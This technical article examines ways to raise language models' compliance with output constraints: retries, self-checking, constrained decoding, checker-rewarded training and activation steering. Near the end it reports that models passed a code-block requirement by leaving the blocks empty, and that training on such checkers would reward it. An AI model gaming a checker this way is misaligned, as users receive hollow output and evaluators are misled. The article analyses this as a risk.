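Real retries help much less than independent attempts would. Vasileva sampled five outputs per prompt from three models and counted a prompt as solved if any of the five satisfied every constraint. At its largest, the gain over a single attempt was 22 points for GPT-5.2, 22 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24 for Llama 4 Maverick. Independent attempts would have gained 53, 54 and 51 points, respectively.

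The formula fails because p is an average over prompts that differ in difficulty. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, a model always succeeds on 14, succeeds 40% of the time on another 40, and never succeeds on the remaining 46. With one attempt per prompt, it succeeds on 30% of prompts on average, as before. With five, it succeeds on the 14 easy prompts and about 37 of the middle group, or 51% in total. The gain is 21 points, close to what Vasileva measured, instead of 53.

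The model failed repeatedly even though its five outputs were almost always different texts. Some of these repeated failures may come from prompts that no text can satisfy, or from correct answers that the checker can't read. Rewording the constraint between attempts might make the failures less alike, though Vasileva did not test this.

Retrying also requires something that can recognise a compliant output. If a judge wrongly passes a share f of violations and wrongly fails a share m of compliant outputs, the share of accepted outputs that really comply is

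p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

The plain GPT-4.1 judge that Su and colleagues tested passed 81% of violations. With p = 0.3, retrying until that judge accepts an output would raise the true compliance rate only from 30% to 35%. With the same team's verifier, which uses code for the countable constraints, the rate would reach 88%. (Both figures assume independent attempts and the error rates from their dataset.)

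### Asking the model to check its own work

A model can also revise a failed output instead of starting again. Vasileva asked three models to check and correct their own outputs. The share of outputs that met every constraint did not change for Claude Opus 4.7, but rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. She suggests that a correction pass fixes outputs that had nearly met the constraints, which would explain why DeepSeek, the least reliable of the three, gained most. Part of DeepSeek's gain may also come from having another chance to finish answers cut off by the token limit.

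To correct a mistake, a model first has to notice it, and older models often didn't. Chen and Wan (2023), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, asked models whether their own sentences satisfied a constraint and compared the answers with a program's verdicts. They measured agreement with the F1 score and concluded that Llama 2 13B understood the constraints well. But its scores are almost the same as those of a judge that always answers "yes":

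| Constraint | Outputs that complied | Llama 2 13B as judge, F1 | Always "yes", F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the given keywords | 84.2% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Put a word in a given sentence | 37.2% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| Put one word before another | 51.3% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Link two words in a given grammatical relation | 35.5% | 52.4% | 52.4% |

The last column is the F1 of a judge that approves every output, 2a/(1 + a), where a is the share of outputs that complied. Chen and Wan also report that models with higher agreement scores wrote more compliant text, but a judge that approves everything would produce the same pattern, because its F1 rises with a.

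Current models are far better judges than earlier ones, but outside feedback is still more dependable for anything a program can measure. For example, the strongest models that Jiang and colleagues tested hit exact lengths almost every time when they revised with feedback from a checker.

### Blocking tokens that break the rule

Constrained decoding stops a model from choosing any token that would break the constraint, whereas with retries the model can still fail. Suppose a help desk wants a model to label each message "low", "medium" or "high". Before generation starts, a program turns this rule into a set of states, each representing how much of a valid label has been written, such as nothing yet, "med" or "high". For each state, the program works out which tokens can come next. At the start, the model can choose "high" or "med", since "med" can still become "medium", but not "The".

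The model then computes its probabilities as usual. Say it gives 60% to "The", 25% to "high", 10% to "low" and 5% to "medium". The program removes "The" and rescales the rest to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. It draws a token, moves to the matching state and repeats. Once the text is "high", the only token that fits is the one that ends the output. Without the mask, the model would probably have written something like "The urgency is high", which a strict checker would reject.

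The program needs only a limited set of states to handle lists of options, dates and other fixed patterns. JSON brackets can be nested to any depth, so for JSON the program also keeps a stack, a record of which brackets are still open. To ban a letter, the program blocks every token that contains it. This can be a big improvement, because the models in Vasileva's benchmark avoided a given letter only 47% of the time, even when that was the only constraint.

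This method works better for bans than for requirements. A program can block a banned word as it appears. To require a word, it can usually only keep the text from ending until the word has appeared, and the model may keep writing without using it. Exact lengths pose a similar problem. The program can block the end token until the fiftieth word and then force the text to stop, but the fiftieth word may be "the", which leaves the last sentence unfinished.

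Constrained decoding cannot enforce tone, humour or subject. Even a successful ban on a word can have side effects, as when models in the Taboo test wrote the answer itself. Constrained decoding also doesn't guarantee complete output, since a token limit can still cut off JSON before its last bracket.

When a prompt has several constraints, enforcing some of them can raise the chance that the output meets them all. In the earlier example of eight independent constraints at 90% each, a mask that guaranteed five of them would raise the all-constraints rate from 43% to 0.9³, or 73%, if it left the other rates unchanged. This may not hold, because a mask can push the model into unfamiliar phrasing, and Vasileva leaves open how far such enforcement would delay the collapse.

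### Whether strict formats make answers worse

A strict format can make a model's answers worse by leaving no room to reason. If a JSON format puts the "answer" field first, the model has to answer before writing any reasoning. A mask that blocks tokens that would break the format can also force the model to continue from words to which it gave a low probability.

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, forced two small open models to begin their solutions to maths problems in a particular way, then measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Forcing Qwen3-8B-Base to begin with a direct answer lowered that share, but doing the same to Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no difference or even helped. The experiment imposed only an opening, not a complete format, but it shows that a few imposed tokens can change whether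 a model finds the solution, and that the effect depends on the model.

Other evidence is also mixed. In 2025, Kwon and colleagues trained a model to follow format instructions in its reasoning, and it became less accurate. In the 2026 Taboo test, however, people guessed correctly more often from descriptions written with tokens blocked than from those written with a ban in the prompt, though the difference may be due to chance.

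Much of the conflict disappears if the format applies only to the final answer. The model can reason freely first, or the format can include a reasoning field before the answer field. Testers can check whether a format still lowers answer quality by comparing answers written with and without it. Compliance rates won't reveal this, since they will be close to 100% whether or not quality drops.

### Training with checkers as the reward

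Developers can also train a model to comply more often without any help at the time of use. In reinforcement learning with checkers, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a checker gives each one a reward. The usual method compares each reward r with the group's average r̄ and standard deviation s:

advantage = (r − r̄) / s

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every response gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

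The choice of reward therefore affects what the model can learn. Pyatkin and colleagues released training prompts for this method along with IFBench. Wei and colleagues used these prompts with a reward that required a response to satisfy every constraint. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded the share of constraints satisfied. Suppose four responses to a prompt with ten constraints satisfy 6, 7, 7 and 8 of them. Under the strict reward, all four get zero and the model learns nothing from them. Under the proportional reward, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the model learns from the best response even though it still breaks two constraints. However, a model can get most of the proportional reward while always breaking the hardest constraint.

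Guo and colleagues created training prompts with many constraints by working backwards from existing responses. A program extracted features such as the number of paragraphs, and a language model proposed constraints that each response already met, on qualities such as tone. The researchers added some of these to the original request and had several models write new responses, from which other models chose the best. The resulting 30,000 examples cover 19 types of constraint.

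They first fine-tuned two small models on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Their test has four levels of difficulty, and these are the all-constraints rates averaged over the levels:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the new examples | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 10.1% |

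Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points for one model and 0.5 for the other. If each level has 200 prompts, as the rounding of the scores suggests, those gains are 14 and 4 more successes out of 800, which chance could explain. The paper's main figures are higher, about 32% for both models, because they average this rate with two easier rates, one for constraints that code checks and one for constraints that a model judges.

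Guo and colleagues also compare their fine-tuned models with Divide-Verify-Refine, a method that checks a model's response during use and has the model repair any failures. The fine-tuned models satisfied all the constraints that code can check about 13% of the time, compared with about 7% for the models using the repair method. But those using the repair method had reached about 11% without it, so this version of the method lowered their score. The comparison does not show that training beats revision in general.

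### Do the gains carry over to new constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on IFEval's constraint types helped less on IFBench, but the results for *RECAST* are harder to interpret. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model's score rose from 76.3% to 77.4% on IFEval and from 57.1% to 61.8% on FollowBench, which adds constraints one at a time, up to five. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did not just learn the patterns in its training data.

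IFEval is weak evidence for that, because its constraints on keywords and length resemble those in the training data. A Llama model fine-tuned only on Guo and colleagues' starting dataset already scored 73.9%, compared with at most 46.4% when fine-tuned on any other instruction dataset they tried. The gain on FollowBench is more convincing, but model judges scored part of that benchmark and part of the training, so the model may also have learned to write responses that such judges score highly.

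Gains from training can carry over to new tasks. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on constraints in ordinary requests, then tested it on maths problems with constraints on the whole response (MathIF) and problems with constraints on the reasoning (ReasonIF).

| Test | Correct answer | Constraints followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, before training | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| MathIF, after training | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |
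| ReasonIF, before training | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| ReasonIF, after training | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% |

The share of responses that were both correct and compliant stayed close to the correctness rate multiplied by the compliance rate. A large gain in compliance therefore produced a much smaller gain in responses a user could accept.

### What the training costs

The same study found that training on constraints made the models worse at finding solutions to maths problems. On problems from the AIME, a difficult competition for American high school students, the share that a model solved at least once fell for every number of attempts from 4 to 32. The models also increasingly began with the answer instead of working through the problem. This may be because the checkers reward compliance whether or not the response contains any reasoning.

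Both trained models still had the ability, and they solved more problems again when Wei and colleagues forced them to start with a step-by-step opening. Training had mostly changed the first few tokens. On AIME problems, "Answer" became the most likely first word, although before training the models had given their new top choice an average probability of only 1.9% and 0.4%.

Training on maths afterwards only partly repaired the damage. Before this second stage, the model solved 33.6% of the problems in some attempts but not in others. Twenty training steps later, that share had fallen to 1.6%. The model now solved nearly half of the problems every time and almost all the rest never, so it had little left to learn from in this kind of training. When the order was reversed, training on constraints sharply reduced the maths performance the model had just gained. A penalty for moving away from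 the earlier model protected its maths performance but made the gains in compliance smaller.

These experiments used two small models and one training run per setting, so another run might give different numbers. *RECAST* reports no such loss, but its tests of general ability could hardly have shown one. Its models scored between 27% and 31% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%.

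Training can also change how much retries help. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths alone, its compliance rate on IFEval rose by 6.5 points. But the share of prompts on which it complied at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points, because it either always complied or always failed on more of them. A service that relies on retries could get worse after an update that raises the model's average score.

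A model may also learn to satisfy the checker instead of the user. Vasileva found that 82% of the outputs that passed a requirement to include code blocks had left the blocks empty. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 100%. Her benchmark was not used to train these models, but training with the same checker would reward an empty block as much as a useful one.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering is an attempt to produce a behaviour by changing a model's internal activity while it writes. The simplest method runs the model on many questions, once with an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase" and once without it. The average difference between the two sets of activity gives a direction v. During generation, the program adds a multiple of it to the activity h:

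h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The method needs no training, but it does need access to the model's internals.

*RealControlBench*, published in October 2026, compares steering with ordinary prompting on five constraints: lower case, a single sentence, no commas, a question at the end, and the closing words "Hope this helps!" A response had to satisfy the constraint and answer the question coherently.

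| Model | No instruction or steering | Instruction in the prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 90.9% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 89.9% | 34.0% |

Steering worked better for lower case than for the other constraints, and no method ever produced the fixed closing words. This is likely because these methods steer the model in much the same way at every token, which suits a feature of the whole text, such as lower case, but not a particular sentence that belongs only at the end.

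Steering can also damage the content. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering shortened reasoning by at most 23%, and with that method accuracy on maths problems fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Asking for shorter reasoning in the prompt cut its length by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

The steered models in the compliance test did not see the instruction, so these results don't show how well steering would reinforce one. It may work better in that role. Balp-Straffon and colleagues, for example, used steering to make Llama 3.1 8B follow its system prompt more often when the user contradicted it. For now, though, anyone who can state a simple constraint in the prompt has little reason to use steering instead.

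### Choosing a remedy

The choice of method depends first on whether a program can check the constraint, and then on whether it can do so before the text is finished.

| Constraint | Where to start | If violations are costly |
|---|---|---|
| Data format or list of options | Constrained decoding, with room to reason first | Also reject outputs that reached the token limit |
| Forbidden word or character | Plain instruction, checker and retries | Block the tokens, then check that the text still makes sense |
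| Length | An acceptable range instead of an exact number | Revision with exact feedback from a word counter |
| Tone, humour or genre | A definition and an example | Several drafts, from which a person chooses |
| Forbidden subject or private fact | Remove the information from the prompt | Have a person review the text before release |

A tester can check whether retries are worthwhile by running a sample of prompts several times and seeing which ones fail. If the same prompts fail every time, more retries will achieve little, and the money is better spent on trying a different wording or an easier constraint. Retries are more useful when different prompts fail each time.

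How many retries to allow depends on their price. Suppose an attempt costs one cent and an editor charges 50 cents to repair a text that still fails. Another attempt pays for itself if it has more than a 2% chance of success. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, a second attempt at a failed prompt succeeds 14% of the time. The chance falls with every round because some of the prompts that can succeed are removed. It is 2.5% after five failures and 1.6% after six, so the program should stop after six attempts and send the text to the editor.

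Some violations, such as revealing a customer's name, are too serious for this calculation. If a model does this in 1% of its texts and a checker catches 95% of the cases, about five texts in every 10,000 will still contain a name. Replacing the names with placeholders before the input reaches the model leaves it with no names to reveal. A program can then put the real names back where they belong.
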